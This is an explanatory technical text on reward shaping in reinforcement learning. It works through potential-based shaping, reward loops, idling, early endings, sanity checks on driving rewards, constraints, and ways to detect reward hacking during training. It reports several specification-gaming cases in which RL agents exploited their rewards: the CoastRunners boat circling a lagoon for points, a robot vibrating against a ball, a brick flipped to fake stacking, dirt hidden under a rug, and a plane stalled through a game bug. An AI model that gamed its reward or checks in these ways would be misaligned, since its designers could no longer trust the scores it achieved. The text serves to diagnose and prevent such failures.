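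Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when the agent will follow the potential early in training. Suppose that every estimate starts at the same value Q₀. After the first try of an action, the new estimate is the shaped reward plus γQ₀. The estimate rises only if

shaped reward > (1 − γ)Q₀

If the estimate for an action rises, an agent that compares estimates will repeat the action. If the estimate falls, the agent will prefer an action it hasn't tried. So a useful hint raises the estimate for steps towards the goal and lowers it for steps away from the goal.

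A potential that ranks the states perfectly can still steer the agent the wrong way. With γ = 0.95 and Q₀ = 1, the threshold is 0.05, so a good step with a shaped reward of 0.03 lowers the agent's value estimate for that step. With Q₀ = −1, the threshold is −0.05, so a bad step with a shaped reward of −0.03 raises the estimate.

Müller and Kudenko's solution is to add a constant to the potential, which leaves the ranking of ordinary states unchanged. They use

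Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) + b / (γ − 1)

which raises the reward for every ordinary step by b. If the task reward for an ordinary step is r, the right choice is b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r. The threshold then becomes F > 0, so the agent repeats exactly those steps for which the original shaping term is positive.

They tested this in a grid where the agent had to get from one corner to the opposite corner. The potential was based on the true number of steps to the goal, so it provided perfect guidance. In the version with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, they tried starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1. For each estimate, only the matching value of b led to the best policy within 250,000 steps. The matching values differ by just 0.05 per step, but with the wrong one the agent's performance didn't improve in that time.

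Another version of the grid gave −1 for every step. This requires b to be about 1, which with γ = 0.95 means lowering the potential of every ordinary state by 20. Endings keep a potential of 0, so the agent earns about 20 extra whenever an episode stops, even if it has only run out of time. Some runs learned the route very quickly, but others kept returning to a place where time had previously run out and didn't learn the route within the training budget.

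*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* gives a sharper example, from a grid with deadly lava. Suppose the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to run from −1 to 0. Since death ends the episode, the lava has a potential of 0, the highest possible. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava earns a shaping term of 0.5, while the best step forward earns at most 0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping terms have the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so only the task reward separates the two outcomes. The agent has to learn this even though dying brings an immediate shaping reward.

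Adding 1 to all the non-terminal potentials changes the shaping reward for entering the lava from 0.5 to −0.5 and lowers the shaping reward for ordinary steps by only 0.01. It also lowers the shaping reward for reaching the goal by 1, so the designer has to check that the task reward at the goal is large enough to make up for this when the agent first gets there.

Müller and Kudenko also tried constant shifts with DQN, an algorithm that replaces the table with a neural network. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 per step. With shifts of zero or below, it learned faster and found better policies than without shaping, while positive shifts left performance close to zero. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to build up speed to leave a valley and loses 1 per step. Only shifts of 0 and 1 produced policies that solved this task reliably, and 1 worked best.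 These results agree with the formula, although both tasks are small and they tried only a selection of values.

### Choosing a potential

Ng and colleagues suggested using the highest achievable value of each state, V*(s), as its potential. In the corridor, these values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Every move to the right then has a shaped reward of 0, and every move to the left has one between −0.08 and −0.19. The agent no longer has to plan ahead, because the best action always has the highest immediate reward. Even with this ideal potential, learning depends on the agent's starting value estimates. On a 25-by-25 grid, Müller and Kudenko found that agents with starting estimates of −1 or 1 didn't learn the route in 100,000 steps. Agents with starting estimates of 0 learned quickly but performed unevenly for a long time, and changing those estimates by 0.01 fixed this.

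In practice, the potential is a rough estimate of V*. Distance to the goal is the simplest choice. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues used it in a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. The agent lost 1 for every step, and γ was 1. A move went in the chosen direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise, so the researchers estimated that a step towards the goal makes about 0.8 cells of progress. Their potential was

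Φ₀(s) = −(number of cells to the goal) / 0.8

In a 10-by-10 grid, for example, the start is 18 cells from the goal and has a potential of −22.5. A step one cell closer to the goal earns −1 + 1.25 = 0.25, and a step one cell further away earns −2.25. Away from the walls, an attempt to move towards the goal earns 0 on average, as it would with the ideal potential. They also tested half this potential, which encourages the same moves less strongly.

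Their second grid used subgoals. The agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach the goal, which makes five subgoals. If the agent has completed n of them, the potential is

Φ₀(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. With t = 50, the potential starts at −45 and rises by 10 with every flag. The 0.5 allows for the agent being, on average, halfway to the next flag. Ng and colleagues compared this with a more finely tuned estimate and with no shaping. According to Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, the shaped agent learned to visit the series of goals faster. Both grids are simple enough for a person to estimate V* well, so they show what a good potential can do and not how easily a designer will find one.

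In long tasks, discounting can make a distance-based potential penalize progress. If every cell of the twenty-move corridor has its own number as its potential, a move to the right from cell i earns a shaping term of 0.9(i + 1) − i = 0.9 − 0.1i. This is positive at first, 0 at cell 9 and negative from cell 10 onwards, where the growth in potential is too small to outweigh the discount on it. Müller and Kudenko use a potential that grows exponentially, with each step forward multiplying it by the same factor. If this factor is larger than 1/γ, every step forward earns a positive shaping term.

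A designer can also get potentials by solving a simpler model of the task and using the values from that solution in the full version. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work that used a value function from a simulated cart and pole to train the physical machine. The value function guided the agent well enough that the researchers could set the discount factor to 0, so the agent considered only its next reward. When the value function was less accurate, they had to raise the discount factor.

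Designers can also let another program supply the potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model trained on images and text, and improves the potential during training. A changing potential still preserves the best policy, provided the agent loses the same number on leaving a state that it gained on arriving. But Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds, and Müller and Kudenko warn that estimates learned under the old potential may be too high or too low for the new one to guide the agent well.

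### A test on a humanoid robot

Most evidence on potential-based shaping comes from grids and other small tasks. Jeon and colleagues tested it on a simulated MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot that had to run at a commanded speed and turn on command. They fixed its arms, which left ten leg joints to control. The basic reward scored how well the robot followed its commands, with penalties for things like jerky movement, high joint forces and falling.

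They then tested three common shaping measures, for keeping the body upright, keeping it at a height of 0.6 metres and keeping the legs symmetrical. One group of agents received each measure directly, as a reward at every step. A second group received only the change in each measure, in the potential-based form. A third group trained on the basic reward alone. Each group had ten training runs, with 4,096 simulated robots in parallel.

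All three groups reached a similar basic reward. The potential-based group learned slightly faster and finished slightly higher, but the researchers call the gain marginal. Its results varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for the basic reward. Robots trained on the basic reward alone tended to run with their legs turned inwards and often failed in fast turns, a problem that both kinds of shaping corrected.

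The two kinds of shaping differed more when the researchers changed the weight of one shaping measure at a time, from a tenth of its original value to ten times it. Agents with potential-based terms performed about equally well across the range, but agents with large direct rewards maximised the shaping measure and neglected the commands. A large reward for an upright body was especially harmful, because a runner's body naturally sways and leans into turns. Even at the original weights, direct shaping kept the average body height at 0.596 metres, close to the target, while the potential-based group averaged 0.639 metres. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of potential-based shaping is easier tuning.

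The small gain in speed doesn't show how much a potential would help with a sparse reward. The basic reward already scored the robot's speed at every step, so the agents had plenty to learn from without shaping.

The researchers also departed from the theorem. They found training unstable with the discounted form and used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead, while keeping γ = 0.99 in the rest of the algorithm. We can write this as

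Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is the safe form. The rest is a direct reward at 1% of its usual strength, so it could in principle change the best policy, but its influence is weak. A designer who makes this choice should still check how much this reward adds up to over an episode. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* applies the same split to its navigation task and finds that the second part can total 3.24 times the largest potential over 324 steps.

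### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem takes the task reward as given, so if that reward is wrong, potential-based shaping keeps the wrong policy optimal. *medR* (2026), a paper on designing rewards for medical treatment, raises this problem. Its basic reward depends on whether the patient dies, and keeping the best policy strictly unchanged would be right only if that alone defined ideal care. The paper therefore still uses potentials to measure a patient's condition, but builds a new reward from them.

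The telescoping sum also applies to policies that a neural network represents, so shaping doesn't change which of them earns the most, but it does change how training moves among them. When a network learns from one state, its estimates for other states change too, so the designer no longer has a table of separate starting values to fill in. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming Wiewiora's equivalence for neural networks, or for agents whose choices depend on the absolute size of their estimates. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* adds that, in practice, if an algorithm trains a separate value estimator, the estimator must receive the shaped reward throughout.

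The original proof also requires a potential that depends only on the state. Some designers want to score actions as well, for instance to suggest braking before a bend. The agent's first action then affects the leftover term −Φ(s₀, a₀), so the total is no longer the same for every policy. Forbes and colleagues explain that the guarantee still holds if the agent adds the potential back to its estimates when it chooses an action. They also describe a 2015 method for turning any reward into a potential-based one without this correction. It seemed to preserve the best policy, but a later proof showed that it did so only for the first action of an episode.

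Exploration bonuses also depend on the history of the episode. A typical one gives the agent 1 for its first visit to a place, 1/2 for the second and 1/3 for the third. Forbes and colleagues point out that an agent near the goal may learn to delay finishing so that it can wander and collect small bonuses.

One method keeps bonuses from changing the best policy by subtracting them later. In the simplest version, the agent collects its bonuses during the episode and loses them all on the last step, adjusted for discounting. If it earns 1 and then 0.5 on the first two steps and the episode ends on the third, the deduction with γ = 0.9 is 1/0.81 + 0.5/0.9 = 1.79. Discounted back to the first step, this is 1.45, which equals the discounted total of the two bonuses. Other versions subtract each bonus a fixed number of steps after the agent earned it. The proof covers any bonus that doesn't depend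 on the agent's later actions, which includes most exploration bonuses.

Forbes and colleagues tested the conversion in a small grid world where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The table gives their results for the largest bonus and a discount factor of 0.995.

| Exploration bonus | Training steps until the agent reliably reached the goal | Average episode length at the end |
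|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 635 |
| Ordinary bonus | 6.07 million | 62 |
| Taken back at the end of the episode | Never | 635 |
| The same, after subtracting the average bonus | 1.26 million | 51 |
| Taken back after 1 step | 5.86 million | 36 |
| Taken back after 10 steps | 1.18 million | 38 |

With the ordinary bonus, the agent reached the goal but took a much longer route than necessary. Taking each bonus back after ten steps shortened the route and cut the training needed to about a fifth. The same proof covers all four converted bonuses, but with one of them the agent never learned the task in 10 million steps. Forbes and colleagues had predicted this kind of trouble, because one huge deduction at the end of an episode at first teaches the agent that the last part, which contains the goal, is bad. They report the spread across 16 parallel copies of the environment, which gives little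 idea of how much the results would vary between separate training runs.

In an easier task, walking along the edge of a cliff, the agent found the shortest route in about 500 episodes with no bonus. With an ordinary exploration bonus, it needed about 4,000 episodes to earn similar rewards and still settled on a longer route. With converted bonuses that had the average subtracted, it learned about as fast as with no bonus, so the conversion removed most of the harm but gave the agent no advantage.

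## Checking a reward for loops, idling and early endings

Jeon and colleagues note in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has relied on simpler, direct shaping terms instead of potentials. These terms are not guaranteed to preserve the best policy, so a designer who uses them has to look for faults case by case. The designer can find many of these faults before training by thinking of a useless behaviour, adding up the reward it would earn, and comparing the total with the return for doing the task.

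### Loops

Suppose the corridor agent, with γ = 0.9, earns 1 for every step towards cell 3 and loses nothing for stepping back. Entering cell 3 still pays a task reward of 1. Walking straight there returns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.52. Stepping back and forth between cells 0 and 1 earns the bonus on every second move:

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26

The agent therefore gets a higher return by never reaching the goal. A task reward above about 3.15 would make walking to the goal better than this loop, but another loop has a higher return. An agent that moves to cell 1 and then goes back and forth between cells 1 and 2 receives the bonus on each of its first two moves, for a return of 5.74. The task reward would have to exceed 3.74 for walking to the goal to be better than this second loop.

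The simplest place to check is cell 2, the last cell before the goal. Entering the goal from there earns the bonus of 1 plus the task reward, while turning back and pacing forever earns 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74. The task reward must therefore exceed 3.74 to make entering the goal the better choice, and this threshold rises steeply as γ approaches 1.

| Discount factor | Turning back at cell 2 and pacing forever | Task reward needed at the goal |
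|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.74 | more than 3.74 |
| 0.99 | 49.75 | more than 48.75 |
| 0.999 | 499.75 | more than 498.75 |

These thresholds scale with the bonus, which is why the earlier bonus of 0.1 did no harm at γ = 0.9 but made the agent avoid the goal at γ = 0.99. A designer who raises γ to make the agent plan further ahead should repeat the check.

Without discounting, no task reward is large enough to stop an agent from repeating a loop that has a positive total reward. In an example from Klassen, every step gives −1, every step in the right direction adds 3, and reaching the goal gives 100. One step forward and one step back give 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can always gain by adding another loop before it finishes. With a time limit, its best plan is to loop until it has just enough time left to reach the goal. Subtracting 3 for each step back brings the loop's total to −2, the reward for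 two ordinary steps, because the added rewards now cancel as they do in potential-based shaping.

Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in their first experiments with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and didn't punish it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. On a lap with a radius of 20 metres, a bicycle gets about 40 metres closer to a distant goal and then moves 40 metres away again. If the agent earned one point per metre of approach and had no penalty for moving away, each lap would earn about 40 points.

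### Rewards the agent can collect again

An agent can loop while staying in one place. Forbes and colleagues recount a case from Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 paper in which a football-playing robot, rewarded for touching the ball, learned to stand beside it and vibrate. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known faults of this kind to shaping terms that were not potential-based.

A designer can check for this kind of loop by multiplying the reward by the fastest rate at which the agent could collect it. If the reward is 0.1 for a touch and 1 for a goal, and the robot can touch the ball five times a second, then two seconds of vibrating against the ball earn as much as a goal, and a minute earns 30. Rewarding only the first touch in each episode would limit the total from touches to 0.1.

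The same check applies to a reward taken from elsewhere. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners with the game's score as its reward. Players score by hitting targets along the course and earn nothing directly for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

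Some invented numbers show how a designer could have spotted the problem. Suppose the course has 40 targets worth 100 points each, and the three in the lagoon reappear every ten seconds. A full race earns 4,000 points from the targets. Circling the lagoon earns 300 points every ten seconds, so it overtakes the full race on the fourteenth circle, after 140 seconds. The designer only needs to know which targets reappear and how long an episode lasts.

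DeepMind (2020) describes the reward for hitting targets as a shaping reward, but in OpenAI's account the score was the whole reward. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, so the agent had no separate reward for finishing. With such a reward, the designers could have repaired the problem by deleting the points for targets or converting them to a potential. OpenAI suggests that human demonstrations, or perhaps a very small amount of human feedback on the agent's attempts, could have helped.

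### Idling

Suppose the reward is 10 for success, −10 for failure and 0 for standing still. If the agent succeeds with probability p, its average reward per attempt is 10p − 10(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 50%. An agent early in training that succeeds 5% of the time averages −9 per attempt. It can improve its return at once by standing still, but then it gets no practice and its success rate stays low.

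The general formula for the success rate at which trying and standing still are equally good is

p = (return for idling − return for failure) / (return for success − return for failure)

With success at 10 and idling at 0, the cost of failure sets this threshold:

| Cost of a failure | Success rate above which trying pays |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8% |
| 1 | 9.1% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 90 | 90% |
| 990 | 99% |

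A low penalty for failure encourages an untrained agent to act instead of idling, but it also affects what the trained agent will attempt. If the penalty is 1, a trained robot facing an unusually hard job with a 10% chance of success still earns more reward on average by trying. That is fine for a robot stacking blocks but unacceptable for one carrying a patient.

A survival bonus can cause idling even when the agent is good at the task. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step has a discounted total of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 if the agent stays alive forever. With a finishing reward of 50, finishing on the next step earns only 1 + 50 = 51. The finishing reward would have to exceed 99 to make that the better choice. A time limit doesn't solve the problem, because waiting one more step earns an extra 1 and discounts the 51 by only 0.51, a net gain of 0.49. The agent's best plan is then to finish at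 the last moment.

The earlier Pacman experiment, where adding a survival reward reduced the number of wins, shows how this can look in training. But a reward per step is harmless if the agent cannot change the number of steps. In one motorway-driving task, the agent earns 1 at every step, but collisions are impossible and the episode never ends. Every policy collects the same bonus, so the bonus doesn't affect which policy is best.

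### Early endings

A small penalty on every time step is a common way to discourage idling. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.1 per step adds up to −10 after discounting if the episode never ends. An agent that can't reach the goal then gets a higher return by falling over immediately if a fall ends the episode with a penalty of only 5.

Falling may also be the better choice for an agent that can reach the goal, if the goal is far away. If reaching the goal only ends the step penalties, falling is better whenever the goal is more than 69 steps away, because the penalties for 69 steps total about 5. A reward of 10 at the goal extends this distance to 138 steps. The designer should therefore do the calculation for the furthest starting position as well as a typical one.

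Raising the penalty for falling above 10 makes waiting better than falling, without necessarily bringing back the idling problem. If success returns 10 in total, waiting forever returns −10 and a fall returns −12, the formula gives a threshold of 2 / 22, or 9.1%. The three outcomes are in the right order, and an agent early in training can still do better by trying than by waiting. However, the agent will again accept a high risk of falling, so these figures suit a simulated robot better than an expensive real one.

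*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) describes ten published driving rewards, one of which makes ending the episode early attractive. In that one, a simulated car driving around a roundabout loses 0.1 every tenth of a second, so it loses 50 if it stands still for the full 50 seconds. The penalty is 10 for a collision and 1 for leaving the lane, and either ends the episode. A car stuck behind an obstacle therefore loses much less by swerving out of its lane than by waiting.

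The fault may rarely show up in training, because the reward also gives the car up to 5 every tenth of a second for driving at a good speed. This strongly favors continuing as long as the car can move. But the designer of a reward like this would need to test what happens when the road is blocked.

### Measuring the wrong thing

A reward can pass all of these checks and still measure the wrong outcome. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov et al., 2017) describes a well-known case in which a simulated robot arm had to place one toy brick on top of another. One version of the reward depended on the height of the first brick's bottom face, and the robot learned to turn that brick upside down.

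If both bricks are 3 cm tall, stacking them puts the bottom face of the upper brick 3 cm above the table. Flipping a brick over on the table also puts its bottom face at 3 cm. A designer can look for this kind of mistake by writing down the measurement that success should produce and then listing every other way to produce it. Here, checking which way up the brick is would distinguish stacking from flipping.

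Knox and colleagues find a subtler problem with rewarding a self-driving car for the fraction of the route it covers. The fractions add up to 1 over a complete trip and driving back cancels earlier progress, so the car can't gain reward by looping. But a car that always stops halfway earns an average of 0.5 per trip, the same as one that completes half its trips and never starts the others. The researchers would much rather have a service that cancels half the time than one that always leaves them halfway to work. If arrival earned an extra reward of 1, the first car would still average 0.5, while the second would average 1.

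### Eight checks on published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into eight sanity checks. They applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in detail, mostly by writing to the original researchers for information missing from the papers. They treat failing any of the first five checks as a fault and failing any of the last three as a warning.

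| Check | Question for the designer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of a result? | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping |
| Order of preference | Does a plainly better drive earn more? | 7 of 9 rewards paid more for a crash than for staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | How many crashes does the reward tolerate before staying parked pays better? | All 9 tolerated more than a rough estimate for drunk teenage drivers |
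| Loopholes | Does the reward encourage something unwanted that the trained agent does? | No catastrophic cases, but one racing car kept to the middle of the track |
| Missing outcomes | Does the reward ignore something that matters? | All 10 rewards did |
| Double counting | Do two parts of the reward measure the same outcome? | No count |
| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust the reward until the agent behaved well? | All 8 groups that described their process did |
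| Incomplete description | Does the paper give the reward, discount factor, ending rules and length of a step? | Only 1 of 10 did |

The shaping terms rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. Each habit is wrong in some situations. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail used shaping, and none of the eight separated the shaping terms from the task reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

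To test the order of preference, the researchers compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. They estimated the return for each, and for a successful trip, without discounting. The table gives four examples.

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Never move | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
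| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Junction with a clear view | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

The appendix lists −515.71 for the crash in the crowd, but its formula gives about −2,342. Only −2,342 leads to the result the researchers report for risk.

The CARLA reward gives 1 for every metre of progress and subtracts only 0.00002 for total damage to the car, plus 2 for leaving the lane. An agent that crashes therefore loses little besides the reward it could have earned on the rest of the trip. Discounting wouldn't stop the reward from ranking the car that crashes above the parked car, because the parked car would still earn 0 and the other car would still earn a positive return before its crash.

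Only the junction and crowd rewards score staying parked above crashing. The third check uses the same formula as for idling to find how high the crash risk can be before staying parked scores better than driving. At the junction, driving scores better if more than (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1), or 83.5%, of trips succeed, so almost one trip in six can end in a crash. Since the trips are only about 20 metres long, that is one crash every 0.11 km. The crowd reward is the strictest of the nine, at 1.02 km per crash. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is still 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 in the United States. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

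To match that rough estimate, a policy would have to drive about 2,000 km between crashes. The CARLA reward gives 1 point per metre, so its collision penalty would have to be about two million points to make staying parked better than driving with more frequent crashes. A policy early in training that crashes every few hundred metres would then learn not to move.

Knox and colleagues reply to this objection that the task reward should describe the finished system's task, however poor the current policy is. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or treating a lower collision penalty as temporary shaping and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. They propose this without testing it.

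They also suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the designer doesn't have to invent exchange rates between minutes, fuel and injuries. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one statistical death at $11.6 million. At that value, a one-in-a-million risk of a death on a trip costs $11.60, which the designer can add to the cost of fuel.

Tuning a reward by trial and error is a warning sign because the result may suit only the conditions of the trial. Designers usually test candidate rewards in short training runs with one algorithm, then train for longer with the best one. A loop that the agent takes a long time to discover may appear only in the final run. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for tuning a shaping term kept separate from the task reward, and for correcting the task reward when observed behaviour changes the designer's view of what the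 task requires.

Their survey covers research papers from before 2022, so it doesn't show how companies train commercial driving systems today. The researchers suspect that the same faults are common in other fields, but they counted them only in driving.

### When to replace a penalty with a constraint

An agent will accept a penalty for bad behaviour if the behaviour earns enough reward in return. This trade-off is appropriate for something like fuel, where the designer is happy to use more to save enough time, but less appropriate for collisions. A limit of "at most one collision in 2,000 km" is much easier to choose and defend than a penalty of "two million points per collision", and it stays the same if the designer later doubles the reward for progress.

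A constraint states such a limit directly. The agent maximises its reward subject to

average cost ≤ K

where the cost counts the unwanted events and K is the number allowed. One common method trains the agent on the reward minus λ times the cost, and adjusts the price λ during training:

new λ = old λ + step size × (average cost − K), but never below 0

For example, suppose the limit is 0.1 collisions per episode and the step size is 0.5. If the agent averages 0.6 collisions, λ rises by 0.25 at each update. If λ becomes so high that the agent stops moving, collisions fall to 0 and λ drops by 0.05 at each update until driving earns more than idling again. A fixed penalty doesn't drop when the agent idles, so the agent has no reason to start moving again. The method still allows violations while λ is adjusting, so it isn't enough on its own where even one violation during training would be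 serious.

A hard constraint prevents the agent from going over the limit. The designer can block the forbidden action or end the episode once the agent has used up its allowance. Blocking is safer for learning, because an agent penalized for each time step can have a reason to break the rule if doing so ends the episode. Both methods require a reliable way to detect violations.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests a penalty of this kind on a cleaning task in a grid of 25 cells, with four pieces of dirt and a bin. A simulated sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, and the agent earns a reward of 1 whenever that count rises by 1. The agent can vacuum up one piece of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin. It can also cover dirt with a rug.

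The fault is visible in the reward's definition. Covering a piece of dirt earns 1, and so does vacuuming it up, but taking it to the bin earns nothing more. Before training, Osei also wrote two fixed policies and ran each on 20 random layouts. The one that covered dirt reached an average sensor count of 24.0 and delivered nothing, while the one that took dirt to the bin reached 23.9 and delivered 3.6 pieces. Two short scripts like these are an easy check for any simulated task.

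Osei then trained an agent on the sensor reward for 500 episodes. In its final run, the agent covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none. Its training also included a potential-based term to guide it to the dirt and the bin, but that term couldn't correct a fault in the sensor reward.

A second agent received a penalty of 2 for each piece of dirt it covered and for any piece it was still carrying at the end. After 800 episodes, it covered no dirt in its final run and delivered two of the four pieces.

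| | Sensor reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor count | 23 | 23 |
| Pieces covered | 2 | 0 |
| Pieces delivered | 0 | 2 |

This is weak evidence that the penalty helped. Each column comes from one run on one layout, and the second agent trained for longer. Demonstrations of honest cleaning also made up half of every training batch for the second agent, and Osei doesn't make clear whether the first agent had them too. The demonstrations could explain much of the improvement.

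The penalty also leaves a loophole that the designer could have found by arithmetic. Covering dirt now loses reward (1 − 2 = −1), but an agent that vacuums up a piece and never delivers it earns 1 immediately and loses 2 only at the end of the episode. With Osei's discount factor of 0.95, a loss of 2 that comes 14 steps later counts as only 0.98, so the agent still gains slightly. In the reported figures, the second agent finished its run with one undelivered piece, although the paper describes its policy as free of abandoned dirt.

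Although the title refers to constrained learning, the experiment uses a fixed penalty. Osei does derive what a hard constraint would guarantee. In this grid, every point of sensor reward comes from a piece that the agent delivers, covers or still holds at the end, so

pieces delivered = sensor reward − pieces covered − pieces still held

If the system allows at most K covered or undelivered pieces, the number delivered is at least the sensor reward minus K. With K = 0, every point of sensor reward corresponds to a piece of dirt in the bin. An agent that never touches the dirt also satisfies this constraint, with no sensor reward and no deliveries, so the designer still has to check that cleaning earns more reward than idling.

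## Detecting reward hacking and plateaus during training

Before training, a designer can calculate the return only for the useless behaviours they think of. The agent may find others, so the designer also has to monitor training. The basic procedure is to log each reward term separately, score the policy on the task reward alone, and watch recordings of whole episodes.

### What to log and how to read it

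A single curve of total reward can hide a failure. Suppose a football-playing agent earns 0.1 for touching the ball and 1 for scoring a goal, and its log contains these averages per episode:

| Training episodes | Reward from touches | Reward from goals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 5,000 | 2.00 | 0.30 | 2.30 |
| 10,000 | 6.00 | 0.15 | 6.15 |
| 20,000 | 9.00 | 0.02 | 9.02 |

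The total rises at every check, but the agent played its best football at 5,000 episodes.

Bahrpeyma notes that in classical shaping, the original objective remains the standard for judging the agent. The designer therefore runs the current policy on test episodes at regular intervals and counts only the task reward. Small changes in this score may be chance. With 100 test episodes and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, so a drop from 50% to 45% between two checks is weak evidence that the policy got worse.

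| Pattern in the log | Likely fault | What to look at next |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped reward rises while the task score falls | Reward hacking | The episodes with the highest shaped reward |
| Both stay flat, with one shaping term stuck near its best value so far | Plateau | Where the episodes end |
| Episodes run to the time limit and earn little task reward | Idling or a loop | Whether the agent is moving |
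| Episodes become very short and earn little task reward | Early ending | Which rule ended them |

These patterns are only a reason to investigate. In Cart Pole, for instance, reaching the time limit is a success because the task is to keep the pole up.

Recordings of an agent's behavior help when a high reward could have two explanations. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, rewarded agents in the Atari game Riverraid for keeping a plane in the air as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the beginning of the level while the game clock kept running. They earned a high survival reward, as a skilled pilot would, but a recording would show that the plane wasn't moving.

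### How a distance reward creates a plateau

Suppose a wall separates the agent from a goal two cells to its right. The only opening is further up, so the agent has to move up four cells, right two and down four. At the end of each episode, it receives a reward of 1 if it has reached the goal. Otherwise, its reward is the negative of its straight-line distance to the goal.

| Moves completed along the route | Distance to the goal | Distance reward | Reward with the starting cell marked as a place to avoid |
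|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| 2 | 2.83 | −2.83 | −0.83 |
| 4 | 4.47 | −4.47 | −0.47 |
| 5 | 4.12 | −4.12 | 0 |
| 8 | 2.00 | −2.00 | 0 |
| 9 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Reaching the goal is still the best policy, but an episode that ends anywhere from the first to the seventh move earns less than one in which the agent stays where it started. An untrained agent rarely gets as far as the ninth move, so it learns from its early episodes to stay beside the wall, which makes it even less likely to find the opening. In the log, the distance term climbs to −2 and stops there, and the success rate stays at zero. A plot of where the episodes end would show them all in one spot.

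Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, first tried a repair by hand on a simple curved track. They marked the place where the agent got stuck as an "anti-goal" and gave every failed episode the reward

min(0, −distance to the goal + distance to the anti-goal)

The last column of the table applies this formula to the wall. The starting cell is now the worst place to finish, and the reward rises as the agent climbs towards the opening. On the track, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal.

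In most tasks the designer doesn't know in advance where the agent will get stuck. Trott and colleagues' method, Sibling Rivalry, estimates this from the agent's own behaviour:

1. Run two episodes with the same policy, starting point and goal.
2. Score each one with the formula above, using the place where the other one ended as its anti-goal.
3. Learn from the episode that ended further from the goal.
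4. Learn from the closer one only if it reached the goal, or if the two ended within a chosen distance ε of each other.

The closer episode usually ends near the place where the policy is settling, so the other episode earns more for finishing away from it. The added reward also disappears without a schedule when one episode reaches the goal. The goal then becomes the other episode's anti-goal, so its two distances cancel. The successful episode earns 1 and the other earns 0, as they would under the task reward.

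Trott and colleagues compared this with the plain distance reward and with two methods that learn from the success-or-failure reward alone. Those two methods were hindsight relabelling and a curiosity bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching situations it predicts badly. Except in Minecraft, the results come from five runs per method.

| Task | Distance reward | Sibling Rivalry | Hindsight relabelling | Curiosity bonus |
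|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a point through a maze | Never reached the goal | Found the goal in every run | Found it in 1 of 5 runs | Rarely found it |
| Walking a four-legged robot around a U-shaped wall | Stuck at the wall | Found the goal in every run | Found it in 3 of 5 runs, without becoming reliable | Found it in 2 of 5 runs |
| Copying a pattern on a 13-by-13 grid of pixels | No progress | Learned the task | Learned it quickly | Failed |
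| Building a structure in Minecraft | Stopped placing blocks | Built accurately | Not compared | Not compared |

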